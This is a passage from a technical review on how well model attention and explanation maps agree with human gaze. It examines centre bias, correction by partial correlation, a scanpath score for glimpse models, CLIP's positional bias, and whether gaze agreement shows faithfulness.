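Simple image statistics look stronger after correction. In the Describe task, spectral residual and edge energy both scored higher than all four trained models. This weakens the claim that the best trained model captures something about gaze that purely image-driven models miss, although both LSTM models stayed ahead in the Social task. The comparison somewhat favours the simple measures, because Christian and colleagues blurred those maps by the amount that gave the best score, while the trained models' maps in the table had no added blur. Edge energy's 3-point lead over ViT-LSTM could easily disappear if the maps were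 treated equally.

### People in the picture

The Social task needed less correction because gaze was less central. The centre prior reached 74 percent of the ceiling in that task, 20 points lower than in the Describe task. Both tasks used the same pictures, so the difference must come from the task or from the two groups of students.

In the Social task, a mask that marks the people in the picture scored 98 percent of the ceiling before correction and 92 percent after. All four trained models scored lower, and Molmo did not beat it either. The mask's high score is hardly surprising, since the instruction is to choose a person and work out what they are attending to. But the mask contains no information about which person matters or what that person is looking at, so a model that had learned the task should be able to improve on it.

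The mask also suggests that, at least on these pictures, a map can mark a main subject in the middle and keep most of its score under partial correlation. People in photographs are often near the center, yet the mask lost only 6 points in the Social task and 8 in the Describe task. The face blobs lost 20 and 25 points, perhaps because faces are more often close to where people tend to look anyway.

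### Why nearly uniform maps scored best

Among the trained models, the maps with the highest raw scores spread their weight almost evenly across the image. Christian and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, as Backhaus and colleagues did for gaze, but divided it by its maximum. The result, H, is 1 when all 196 patches get the same weight and 0 when one patch gets all of it, and 196ᴴ is the effective number of patches covered. Human fixation maps covered about 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task, while the Transformer models covered between 91 and 148. Both LSTM models had an H of about 0.999, or 195 of the 196 patches.

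An entropy that high means the weights typically differ from their average by only about 10 percent. A uniform map would give each patch 0.51 percent of the weight, and these maps give most patches between 0.46 and 0.56 percent. Averaging over all the words in a caption may explain part of this flatness, since a model could attend to a dog for one word and a ball for another. But the Transformer maps are also averaged over words and are much sharper.

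A nearly uniform map can score well because Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the patches' weights. In the five-cell picture from the first section, human fixations are distributed as (0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.15, 0.25). The map (0.1980, 0.1995, 0.2020, 0.1995, 0.2010) is uniform to within 1 percent, but it ranks the cells in the same order as the human fixations, so its Spearman correlation is 1. A map that puts 96 percent of its weight on the third cell, where people looked most, and 1 percent on each of the others scores only 0.73.

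Das and colleagues chose rank correlation so that the score wouldn't depend on the softmax temperature, a setting that makes a model's attention weights more peaked or more even without changing their order. This is reasonable when the question is only where the model's attention falls. But raising every weight in an LSTM map to the twentieth power would leave its score unchanged, even though a patch 10 percent above average would then get about 55 times the weight of one 10 percent below, and the map would look sharply focused.

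Flatness alone therefore can't explain the LSTM models' scores. Rank correlation depends on the order of the patches, and an order that declines smoothly from the middle to the edges is likely to score reasonably well. Every patch has equal weight, so ranking the many neglected patches near the border correctly counts as much as finding the few that people looked at most. The LSTM maps also changed less between the two tasks than human gaze did, as a pattern that mostly follows the frame of the picture would. An LSTM model's maps of the same picture for the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people and 0.35 for the Transformer models.

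A map this flat is weak evidence of how the model produced its caption, whatever its score. A decoder that weights all patches within 10 percent of one another receives nearly a plain average of the picture, and the small differences between patches may have had little effect on the caption.

Very sparse maps have the opposite problem. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, searched for small regions that decide a model's answer. Their method adjusts a mask until blurring the marked region makes the answer much less likely and restoring that region alone brings it back, with a penalty for marking too much. The resulting maps had rank correlations with the human maps of Das and colleagues of −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision, and the overlap was about 1 percent.

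Xing and colleagues read this as a sign that the models can focus on very different regions from people. But a tiny region overlaps little with a broad human map even when it lies inside that map. And if most of a map is close to zero, the ranking of its values depends on minute differences that may mean nothing. That would explain a score near zero but not a consistently negative one, for which Xing and colleagues offer no reason. Correlating their maps with a central blob would show whether the values rise towards the edges.

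### Blur, other measures and brain responses

To test whether smoothness explains the decoder result, Christian and colleagues blurred every model's maps at eleven widths and chose the best width for each. Blurring raised all the scores, by 3.5 to 14.4 points, and left the four models in the same order. In the Describe task, CNN-LSTM rose to 92.8 percent and ViT-LSTM to 91.7, still just short of the centre prior's 94. Rougher maps therefore don't fully explain why the Transformer models scored lower. But the check used raw scores, so it is unclear whether blurred maps would keep their order after correction. Blurring can also add a central bias if the software treats everything beyond the border as black, which darkens the edges.

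They also repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC, shuffled AUC and histogram intersection. The LSTM models scored higher in all 20 comparisons. Shuffled AUC is the most informative of these measures because it discounts a general preference for the centre differently from partial correlation. It took its comparison points from the most-viewed pixels of all the pictures in the task. On this measure, the LSTM's lead was significant even for the CNN pair in the Describe task, where partial correlation had been inconclusive.

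The other four measures add less information than a reader might expect. Pearson correlation, NSS and AUC also ignore how flat a map is, and all three reward maps for marking the centre. Histogram intersection adds up the smaller of the two values in each cell, so it does take flatness into account, but it favours maps that spread their weight widely. In the five-cell picture, a uniform map scores 0.75, while the map from the first section that marks the object scores 0.60.

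In a separate experiment, Christian and colleagues used the attention maps to predict brain responses from eight people who had viewed about a thousand pictures in a scanner while keeping their eyes on the centre. This design removes central bias because the prediction relies on differences between pictures, so a central blob that is the same for every picture contributes nothing. The decoder made no overall difference (p = 0.86), and the CNN was clearly the better encoder, which is the reverse of the gaze results. This doesn't show that the gaze results are wrong, because brain responses depend on much besides attention, and in the early visual areas plain edge energy predicted them better than the trained models did.

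Christian and colleagues mention two limits of their study. First, people explore a new picture one fixation at a time, whereas a model takes in all 196 patches at once, so a map that covers most of the picture may match the exploratory fixations without reflecting any similar process. Second, the Transformer decoders had four layers and about 27 million parameters, while the LSTM decoders had one layer and 14 to 20 million parameters. The part of the decoder effect that remains after correction could therefore come from size or depth instead of the attention mechanism.

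## Scanpaths on small object pictures, and a score that subtracts the centre

A captioning model processes a whole picture at once, so its attention map has no order to compare with the order in which a person looks around. Hard-attention models instead process a picture through a series of small glimpses, choosing where to take each one, which produces a scanpath. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* compares these scanpaths with human ones on 9,116 small pictures of single objects. A policy of always looking at the centre beat the trained models on some standard measures, so Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi designed a score that corrects for this.

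### How the model chooses where to look

The design goes back to *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), where the network never has access to the full image, only to what a limited sensor extracts around one point. The classifier in the gaze comparison is a later version called MRAM, which Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Emergence of Fixational and Saccadic Movements in a Multi-Level Recurrent Attention Model*, introduced. It goes through these steps 12 times per picture:

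1. Cut out a small square patch at the current fixation. Some versions also cut out a larger square around the same point and shrink it to the same number of pixels, which gives a blurry view of the surroundings.
2. Feed the result and its position into a recurrent layer, a part of the network that keeps a running memory.
3. Use that layer's state to compute a probability for each possible position, and draw the next fixation at random from those probabilities.
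4. Pass the layer's output to a second recurrent layer, which accumulates evidence about what the object is.

After the last glimpse, the second layer's state determines the category.

Gradients can't pass through the cutting of a patch, so the network has to learn where to look by trial and error. It does this by minimizing

L = −Σₜ (R − bₜ) log π(ℓₜ | hₜ)

where R is 1 if the final classification is right and 0 if it is wrong, bₜ is the reward the network expected, and π is the probability it gave to position ℓₜ when the first layer was in state hₜ. If a run turns out better than expected, training makes all its fixations more likely, including useless ones. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, give credit more precisely in a newer glimpse model, by rewarding each fixation for how much it reduced the classification loss. Neither model learns from human gaze.

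A Grad-CAM map is computed after the network has classified the image, so it doesn't affect the answer. A glimpse model's scanpath is part of how the model reaches its answer, because it determines which pixels reach the classifier and can therefore affect the result. However, the scanpath shows only which pixels the classifier received, not which ones it used within each glimpse.

The scanpath also matters less when each glimpse covers more of the picture. In their earlier paper, Pan and colleagues found that an older design, which starts with an overview of the whole image, kept its glimpses in one small area. They think the overview was so informative that the model never learned a proper gaze policy. In the gaze comparison, they tried patches 2 to 32 pixels wide, and the original pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

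### The pictures and the viewers

The human scanpaths come from Gaze-CIFAR-10, a dataset from *Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025). Li, Xue and Su built it from the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard classification set with ten categories. They used a neural network to enlarge each picture to 1,024 pixels so that people could see the details. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets then looked at the pictures for five seconds each. With one recording per picture, each person viewed 3,000 pictures on average.

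Each recording contains 176 gaze positions, about 35 per second, so the positions are moment-by-moment samples, not fixations. Pan and colleagues used 12 fixation steps per picture to match the model's 12 glimpses.

Gaze in this dataset is strongly central, partly because the object is usually in the middle, but it probably still contains some information about each picture. Li and colleagues raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 81.2 to 84.2 percent by giving it the gaze recording along with the picture, and a central tendency common to all pictures couldn't have helped it tell them apart. But some of the gain may have come from the extra trainable layers, and swapping the recordings between pictures would show how much.

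### What staring at the centre scores

Wang, Nagasawa and colleagues (2026) benchmarked ten scanpath measures on charts and user interfaces in *Is This It?*, and noted that there is no consensus on which to use. Pan and colleagues used four: dynamic time warping (DTW), ScanMatch, NSS and AUC. DTW pairs up the points of two scanpaths in order, letting one point match several in a row, and adds up the distances between the pairs, so a lower total means the scanpaths are more alike. ScanMatch turns each scanpath into a string of letters that stand for regions of the picture, then scores how well the two strings align, with 1 for identical strings.

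They calculated three reference scores for each measure:

| Reference | DTW | ScanMatch | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scanpath compared with itself | 0.003 | 1.000 | 6.052 | 0.995 |
| Always the centre | 702 | 0.300 | 1.145 | 0.652 |
| Always a corner | 2,024 | 0.013 | −0.053 | 0.541 |

The centre policy closes 65 percent of the gap between the corner and human reference scores on DTW, 29 percent on ScanMatch, 24 percent on AUC and 20 percent on NSS.

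For a policy that never moves, DTW has nothing to do with timing. It is simply the sum of the distances from one spot to the 12 human fixations. A score of 702 therefore puts the average fixation 58.5 pixels from the centre. Li and colleagues store gaze positions in a frame 224 pixels wide, where evenly spread fixations would be about 86 pixels from the centre on average. (The corner policy's score fits a frame of this size.)

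DTW also tends to penalize movement. Suppose two people's fixations are equally spread around the centre, but they move independently. The average squared distance between their fixations is then twice the average squared distance from either person's fixations to the centre. DTW's flexible pairing reduces this difference, but a real person's scanpath could still match another person's less well than the centre policy does.

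### How the corrected score works

The Gaze Consistency Score, or GCS, combines all four measures in three steps. The first puts them on a common scale, with 0 for the corner policy and 1 for the human reference:

M̃ = (M − M_corner) / (M_human − M_corner)

The second subtracts the centre policy's normalized score, so a policy gets credit only for what it scores above the centre:

M̃ − M̃_centre = (M − M_centre) / (M_human − M_corner)

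The third averages the four differences and adds a term for human-like movement:

GCS = ¼ Σ (M̃ − M̃_centre) + λ · exp(−d/τ)

Here λ is 0.1, τ is a constant, and d is the root mean square relative error over six scanpath statistics: total length, average jump size, average distance from the centre, area covered, variety of directions, and a collapse rate, which is presumably how often gaze gets stuck in one spot. The movement term can add at most 0.1. Pan and colleagues included it so that a policy couldn't score well just by overlapping with human gaze in the centre.

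The highest GCS was 0.029, for a model with an 8-pixel patch and a moderately wide blurry surround. Pan and colleagues call this the "sweet spot" between seeing too little and seeing too much. These are its results on three of the measures:

| Measure | Model | Centre policy | Model, normalized | Centre policy, normalized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | 835.5 | 702.2 | 0.587 | 0.653 | −0.066 |
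| NSS | 0.401 | 1.145 | 0.074 | 0.196 | −0.122 |
| AUC | 0.681 | 0.652 | 0.308 | 0.243 | +0.065 |

The model does better than the centre policy only on AUC. The three differences add up to −0.123, so to match the centre policy before the movement term, the model would have to score at least 0.123 higher on ScanMatch, or about 0.42 compared with the centre policy's 0.300. This is unlikely, since Pan and colleagues report that many of the trained policies were close to the centre policy on ScanMatch.

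If the model's ScanMatch score equals the centre policy's, the average of the four differences is −0.031. The movement term must then have added about 0.060 to bring the total to 0.029. So the best model's positive score almost certainly comes from the movement term, and the model does worse than the centre policy on the four scanpath measures taken together.

### Does the weight of the movement term matter?

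Pan and colleagues report that varying λ from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the qualitative pattern across viewing conditions. The published scores are compatible with this. The last column of the next table removes the movement term, again assuming that every model's ScanMatch score equals the centre policy's. A difference of 0.04 between the two scores would change a figure in that column by 0.01.

| What the model sees | Accuracy | Scanpath length, pixels | GCS | GCS without movement term |
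|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-pixel patch, moderate surround | 58.5% | 191 | 0.029 | −0.031 |
| 12-pixel patch only | 61.3% | 210 | 0.026 | −0.034 |
| 6-pixel patch, wide surround | 57.4% | 158 | 0.016 | −0.039 |
| 20-pixel patch, wide surround | 56.5% | 124 | 0.011 | −0.040 |
| 8-pixel patch only | 65.3% | 330 | 0.006 | −0.055 |

The order stays the same, but every score becomes negative. The movement term adds a nearly constant 0.05 to 0.06 to each of these models' scores. Their claim about the pattern can therefore be right, but the term's weight decides whether any model appears to beat the centre. This weakens their further claim that a narrow range of viewing conditions remains meaningfully above the centre baseline.

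The zero line also leaves out the centre policy's own movement term. If τ is 1 and the centre policy is off by 100 percent on every statistic, the formula gives it 0.1 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.037, more than the best model's entire score. A fair comparison would calculate the real figure, which could be much lower because a policy that never moves could be off by far more than 100 percent on the collapse rate.

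Pan and colleagues argue that the best model balances distance from the centre, coverage and variety of direction better than the others, so it isn't just more central. But the score already includes these statistics, so they aren't independent evidence for it. Because one of them is the average distance from the centre, a model can still earn a little credit for being as central as people are.

### What subtracting the centre leaves in

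Subtracting the centre policy's score can show whether a model scores higher than that policy, but it doesn't remove the centre's influence from a comparison between models. The same amount is subtracted from every model, so their order doesn't change. A model that gets its score by fixating near the middle keeps its lead over one that moves to an object near the edge. Partial correlation adjusts each map according to how central it is, so it can reverse the order. In GCS, only the movement term can change the ranking that the normalized raw scores would give.

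The human reference is also a problem because it compares each scanpath with itself. Pan and colleagues describe it as human-human agreement, but they had only one recording per picture and so could not compare two people. The top of the scale is therefore a perfect match rather than a ceiling based on how well people agree with each other.

This also affects how much each measure counts, because a higher human reference shrinks the differences below it. On MIT300, one viewer predicted the others' gaze with an NSS of 1.65 and an AUC of 0.80. Using those values as the human reference would increase the best model's NSS deficit from 0.12 to 0.44, but its AUC advantage only from 0.065 to 0.11. MIT300 contains different pictures, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of reference matters.

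A better correction, adapted from Peacock and colleagues' test for saliency maps, would score each model scanpath against human scanpaths on other pictures and subtract the result. Recording a second viewer for a few hundred pictures would provide a realistic human ceiling.

### Accuracy and human-like scanpaths

The most accurate model, which received only an 8-pixel patch with no surround, classified 65.3 percent of the pictures correctly but had a GCS of 0.006. The most accurate models with moderate and wide surrounds had a GCS of −0.010 and −0.015, respectively. Across all the models, accuracy and GCS were only modestly related. This fits the training, which rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reaches it. All of these models were weak classifiers compared with Li and colleagues' vision transformer, which reached 81.2 percent on the same dataset without gaze.

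Pan and colleagues also tracked how quickly each model's confidence in the right category rose. Models with very small patches moved a lot without gaining much evidence, while those with very wide views had less need to move. The best-scoring model was in between, but it still explored much less than people did, with an average scanpath of 191 pixels compared with 430 for people. Pan and colleagues therefore describe it as human-like only relative to the other models.

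They acknowledge that the results come from one dataset, one family of models and one main random seed. They tried 12 patch sizes in each of three viewing conditions, and the best of the 36 models beat the best one without a surround by only 0.003. Training with another seed could easily reverse that difference, so the evidence for an optimal patch size with a blurry surround is weak. The finding about the measures is more secure because it doesn't depend on training. Even the model with the best DTW score (783.6) was farther from the human scanpaths than a policy that never moved.

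## Models that favour the centre themselves

A central explanation map may correctly show that the model relied on the middle of the picture, either because the main subject was there or because the model gives the middle more weight whatever it contains. In that case, removing the centre's contribution from the score also removes real agreement between the model and people.

Partial correlation can't detect when this happens, because it uses only three numbers. Suppose a fixation map and an explanation map each correlate with the centre prior at 0.8, and with each other at 0.7. The corrected score is

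(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.17

The result is the same whether the maps overlap because both mark a dog in the middle of the image or because people looked there from habit and the model's map was central for an unrelated reason. The raw score of 0.7 is the fairer description in the first case, and 0.17 is fairer in the second.

Shuffled AUC has a similar problem because it also discounts the centre. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) shows a photograph on which a saliency model got a higher shuffled AUC than the viewers' own fixation map. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) proposes taking the comparison points from pictures with very different fixations instead. A map that marks a central subject would then keep its credit, but so would a plain central blob on the same picture.

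### Off-centre objects and CLIP

Some models favour the centre. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and many larger vision-language models use its image encoder. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues tested 17 models of this type on 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The 105 photographs with the object on the furniture were the "centre" set, because the object was on average 6 percent of the picture's diagonal from the middle. In the other 313, the average distance was 19 to 27 percent.

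Each model chose between four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both (the right answer) and an unrelated distractor. The measure of centre bias was accuracy on the centre set minus accuracy on the off-centre set. Here are five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Centre | Off-centre | Centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 |
| SigLIP (512) | 97.1 | 69.6 | 27.5 |
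| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14 (336) | 89.5 | 33.5 | 56.0 |

All 17 models did worse on the off-centre set, by 17.5 to 56.0 points. Eight of them scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they must have consistently chosen a wrong description, probably one that left out the object.

But the two sets of photographs differ in more than position. An object under a chair may look smaller than one on top of it, or be in a less usual place. Chew and colleagues therefore built a second test, called GRID, by pasting small pictures of clothes, food, animals and vehicles onto textured backgrounds. Each picture appeared at the same size in the central cell of a grid and in a random cell of the outer ring. The average accuracy of four models on GRID fell from 25.5 percent in the centre to 22.1 percent in the outer ring,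 compared with a fall from 77.6 to 41.3 percent for the same models on the photographs.

The pasted pictures were tiny and the models often failed even in the centre, so they had less accuracy to lose. They still lost about 14 percent of their accuracy on GRID, compared with 47 percent on the photographs. This suggests that position itself has an effect, but that much of the gap on the photographs comes from size or context.

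Chew and colleagues think the cause is the way these models summarize a picture. Many CLIP models use the extra summary token described in the first section. To see what the resulting vector x contains, they approximated it as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, the columns of C, by minimizing

‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight in w at least 0

The second term pushes most weights to zero. In one photograph with a dog in the middle, "dog" was among the concepts with the most weight. When the dog was near the edge, "dog" disappeared from the list and "table" stayed at the top. In attention maps from another photograph, the summary token attended mainly to a table, while the tokens for individual patches still attended to a bottle and a wall socket. So the model had information about these objects but seems to have lost it when forming the summary.

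This explanation rests mainly on individual examples. It also can't explain the bias in every model, since Chew and colleagues found it in CLIP variants without a summary token.

They tried two ways of reducing the bias without retraining. One uses an object detector to draw red boxes around the objects. On the photographs, this raised average off-centre accuracy by 7.7 points, but centre accuracy fell from 70.1 to 63.2 percent, and that drop accounts for almost half of the narrowing of the gap between the two. On GRID, the boxes widened the gap.

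The other method stops the summary token from attending to itself in the last layer, and rescales its attention to the N patches so that it sums to 1:

Ã₀ⱼ = A₀ⱼ / (A₀₁ + … + A₀ₙ)

The method raised off-centre accuracy by 8.9 points and centre accuracy by 4.6 in the four models tested. On GRID, the gap between the two stayed the same. The method keeps the proportions of attention between patches, so it doesn't move any attention from the centre to the edges. An explanation map made from one head's attention would therefore have exactly the same correlation with gaze before and after, even though the model's answers had improved.

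### Where positional preferences come from

Models probably learn to favour the centre from photographs. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) found that objects are usually near the middle in several standard training sets, including ImageNet and COCO, and that networks are less accurate near the edges as a result. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs, filling in the gaps and pasting the objects back in the centre or the top right corner. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 45.8 percent in the centre to 36.7 percent in the corner when the object was a quarter as wide as the picture, but only from 72.4 to 70.2 percent when it was half as wide.

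Further training a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background shrank the gap for small objects to 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the positional preference comes largely from the training pictures. The Grad-CAM examples also show why off-centre objects matter for explanation maps. One network recognized a fish in the middle of a picture, but when the fish was away from the middle, the network relied on the background and predicted "zucchini". If a map marks the background in that case, it differs from human gaze because the network did use the background.

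Some vision-language models favour positions other than the centre. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, arranged pictures in a 3 × 3 grid and asked whether any of them matched a caption. They used 10,000 captions and put the matching picture in each of the nine cells in turn. Gemma3n was most accurate when the match was in the middle cell, at 91.6 percent. LLaVA-v1.6 was least accurate when the match was in that cell, at 65.9 percent, and reached 77.8 percent when it was in the middle of the top row. Zhu and colleagues trace the differences to the language model, which processes the patches in order, so earlier patches can't use information from later ones. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that open-source models shown two pictures side by side tended to describe the left one first, even after training on Arabic, which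 is read from right to left.

A central prior does not correct for these other preferences. For example, a model's preference for the top row can reduce its map's agreement with human gaze regardless of the picture's content, and that loss remains after the correction.

### A centre bias in free viewing but not in search

In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang compared people with Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on 4,887 everyday scenes. Ten people had searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had viewed the scene freely to remember it. The models received similar instructions and listed the points they would look at, in order of priority. Zhang made maps from the top five points in each of 20 answers.

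In the 2,413 scenes that didn't contain the target, Qwen's search maps correlated at 0.45 with human search fixations and 0.19 with free-viewing fixations. Its free-viewing maps correlated at 0.48 with free-viewing fixations and 0.35 with search fixations. The models had no training on gaze, so this is evidence that the points they choose depend on the task.

Zhang also measured how far the points and fixations were from the centre of the scene. People were centre-biased under both goals, though slightly less when searching, while the models were centre-biased only in free viewing. For the first point or fixation, changing the goal affected the models' distance from the centre differently from people's (interaction between source, model or person, and goal: F(1, 2412) = 275.80, p < 0.001). The F value is large partly because there were so many scenes. The effect was small, with a generalized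 eta squared of 0.021, compared with 0.160 for the overall difference between people and models.

Zhang infers that the models' search predictions are less subject to the physical and experimental constraints on human gaze. People, unlike the models, have to move their eyes from one place to another, and in the search task they always started from a dot in the centre. Qwen's responses often concluded that the target was absent and then listed plausible places for it, which isn't much like a human search.

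The models' lack of centre bias in search also suggests that likely hiding places in these scenes are not especially central. If so, people's centre bias during search comes mostly from how they move their eyes, and removing it would mainly remove error. The models' centre bias in free viewing more likely comes from photographer bias in the pictures, because a fixed preference for the middle should have shown up in both tasks.

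Zhang measured the distance for the points the models named, so none of this shows whether the models favour the centre internally. Named points can differ a lot from attention weights. In free viewing of the target-absent scenes, Gemma's named points correlated with human gaze at 0.42, but a map of its attention weights correlated at only 0.13.

Zhang's maps were not corrected with a centre prior. One analysis subtracted each scene's free-viewing map from its search map, then correlated the models' difference maps with people's. On the target-absent scenes, the correlation was 0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma. Subtraction cancels any centre bias that is equal in both tasks. But the search maps were less central for both people and models, so the difference maps probably share a dip in the middle that raises the correlation somewhat.

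### What the correction removes

Whether a centre prior removes error or real agreement depends on why the maps are central.

Sometimes people look at the centre only out of habit. In *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes*, Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler divided a display into four quadrants and controlled where the content was within each one. When they scrambled the quadrants, people still tended to look near the middle of each, so photographer bias couldn't be the reason. The correction removes only error if a model has no such tendency, or if its map is central because of a processing step, such as a blur that darkens the edges.

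With photographer bias, the subject's position affects both maps. A lighthouse in the middle of a photograph draws people's gaze and gives a classifier its evidence, so the correction removes some real agreement. If every photograph had the same central subject, the prior would be nearly identical to each fixation map and almost nothing would be left to score.

In practice, the centre prior reflects both viewers' habit of looking at the centre and the content that appears there. In *DeepGaze III*, Kümmerer, Bethge and Wallis (2022) estimated how much each contributes for the MIT1003 photographs. Their model predicts each fixation from the picture, the previous fixations and a centre prior, and it can give the prior less weight when the picture and previous fixations already explain part of the bias. Image content alone explained 30.8 percent of the centre bias, previous fixations alone explained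 22.6 percent, and the two together explained 43.8 percent. They attribute the rest to a pure preference for the centre. On this estimate, roughly a third of what the correction removes could be real agreement about content. The share would differ for other pictures, and might be larger with a model that recognized more of the content.

A model's own centre bias is harder to classify as error or signal. Suppose a CLIP model's summary token attends to a table in the middle of a photograph and misses a dog at the edge, and a viewer also looks at the middle out of habit. Their agreement is a coincidence if the question is whether the model and the viewer selected the same content for the same reason, so the correction rightly removes it. But if the question is whether the model relied on the area where people look, the agreement is real and the correction removes signal.

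The human and model biases may have a common origin. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that people learn their bias partly from well-framed pictures. If a model learned the same bias from its training photographs, the similarity would be real, but it would not show how the model handled a particular picture.

### Moving the subject

Researchers can separate these causes by moving the subject, for example by cropping a photograph so that its subject is off-centre and recording new gaze on the cropped version. Gaze drawn by the subject should move with it, while people's viewing habit should stay with the middle of the visible picture, as Mairon and Ben-Shahar found when they moved whole pictures around the screen.

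Cropping also removes content that may have mattered. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) compared cropping with shrinking the picture and placing it inside a larger frame, which keeps all the content but adds an unusual border. They found that moving a picture by a single pixel could change a network's top answer up to 30 percent of the time, depending on the network and the method. These were older networks, but a change in the explanation map could still come from sensitivity to any shift, so researchers need to test several off-centre positions instead of one.

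Researchers could also match existing pictures by the position of their subject. Fatima and colleagues measure how central an object is as 1 minus the larger of its horizontal and vertical distances from the image centre. This measure, along with the direction of the offset, could be used to group pictures with subjects in similar places. Within each group, researchers could then run Peacock and colleagues' test, which compares a map's score against gaze on its own picture with its score against gaze on other pictures. A higher score on its own picture would show agreement about something more specific than the subject's rough position. Unlike Das and colleagues' method of dropping central human maps, this approach selects pictures by their content, so it doesn't automatically penalize a model for marking places where people looked.

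The most informative design shows the same content at many positions. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *CIVET*, placed each of 72 simple objects in all 81 cells of a 9 × 9 grid and found that the accuracy of vision-language models depended heavily on the cell. The same approach would work for explanation maps. In this small example, a model gives every cell a weight of 0.1, adds 0.5 for the object and adds 0.2 for the middle cell:

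| Position of the object | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The object was in each cell equally often, so the extra 0.2 in the middle of the average map is the model's positional preference. This preference can't be identified from the map with the object in the middle alone, because a model that had no preference and added 0.7 for the object would produce the same row. Subtracting the preference from each map leaves the part that depends on where the object is. Doing the same with human gaze would give separate scores for agreement about content and for shared positional bias.

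This assumes that the two influences add together. They may not, as when a CLIP model misses an object entirely because it is near the edge. The human data would also take more work to collect, since people remember pictures and each version would need new viewers. The position-controlled model studies described here measured accuracy, so they show that positional preferences exist but not how much these preferences change a gaze-agreement score.

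### The centre of the object

People tend to look near the middle of objects, even when the objects are away from the middle of the picture. Borji and Tanner (2015), in *Reconciling saliency and object center-bias hypotheses in explaining free-viewing fixations*, studied this with 17 people who viewed 60 pictures for 30 seconds each. They chose pictures with less photographer bias and several off-centre objects, and left out people and animals, whose most interesting parts are often at one end.

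The researchers traced the outline of each object, found its centre of mass and divided the object into ten rings of equal area. If people looked evenly across an object, half of their fixations on it would be in the inner five rings. For 200 of the 311 objects, more than half were. The exceptions included swords and microphones, which have most of their detail at one end.

Simple visual features were also stronger near the middle of objects, so people might have been looking at those. To check, Borji and Tanner combined a saliency map S with a map O that was brightest at the centre of each object:

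(1 − β)S + βO

On the first set of pictures, the best combination of the saliency and object maps had an NSS of 1.45, compared with 1.33 for the saliency map alone and 1.08 for the object map alone. On a larger set of 700 pictures, the combination had an NSS of 1.71, compared with about 1.45 for each map alone. The object map therefore adds information that this saliency model lacks, although a better saliency model might already contain some of it.

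A coarse Grad-CAM map that peaks in the middle of an object could score well because of this tendency, even if the network relied on a detail near the object's edge. Correcting for bias towards the centre of the picture wouldn't reveal the problem when the object is off to one side. A useful extra baseline would be a map with a blob at the centre of each object. An explanation map that scores no higher than this baseline may have found the right object, but its score isn't evidence that it marks the parts people looked at.

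## Whether agreement with gaze shows how a model reached its answer

Even with every positional bias removed, a gaze-agreement score only measures how closely an explanation map matches a map of where people looked. A high score shows that the explanation looks reasonable to people (plausibility), but not that it marks what the model used (faithfulness). If a network recognizes a dog from the grass around it, a map that outlines the dog is plausible but unfaithful.

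The two properties are easy to confuse because "fidelity" is used for both. Stefani and colleagues use it for the agreement of explanation maps with human gaze, while other researchers use it for faithfulness to the model. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Back to the Baseline* that explanation maps invite confirmation bias, because a map can make sense to researchers and still misrepresent the model.

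### Deleting and inserting parts of the picture

The usual tests of faithfulness change the picture and watch the model's output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, ran the deletion test on image classifiers as follows:

1. Rank all parts of the picture by their value in the explanation map.
2. Replace the top 1 percent with random colours and record the network's confidence in its class.
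3. Replace the next 1 percent, and continue for 100 steps.
4. Measure the area under the resulting curve. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly.

The insertion test starts with a black picture and restores the parts in the same order, so a faithful map makes confidence rise quickly. With S steps and p(y) the confidence in class y, the two scores are roughly

deletion = (1/S) Σₛ p(y | picture without its top s parts)

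insertion = (1/S) Σₛ p(y | blank picture plus the top s parts)

The five-cell picture from the first section shows how far these scores can depart from gaze agreement. Suppose the network's confidence is the sum of what the visible cells contribute, and the contributions are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. The map that marks the object has exactly these values, so it is faithful by construction. Deleting cells in its order leaves confidences of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, an average of 0.15. Other orders give these results, averaged over ties:

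| Map | Correlation with human gaze | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Map that marks the object | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Human fixations | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Random order | – | 0.40 |
| Centre prior | 0.77 | 0.53 |

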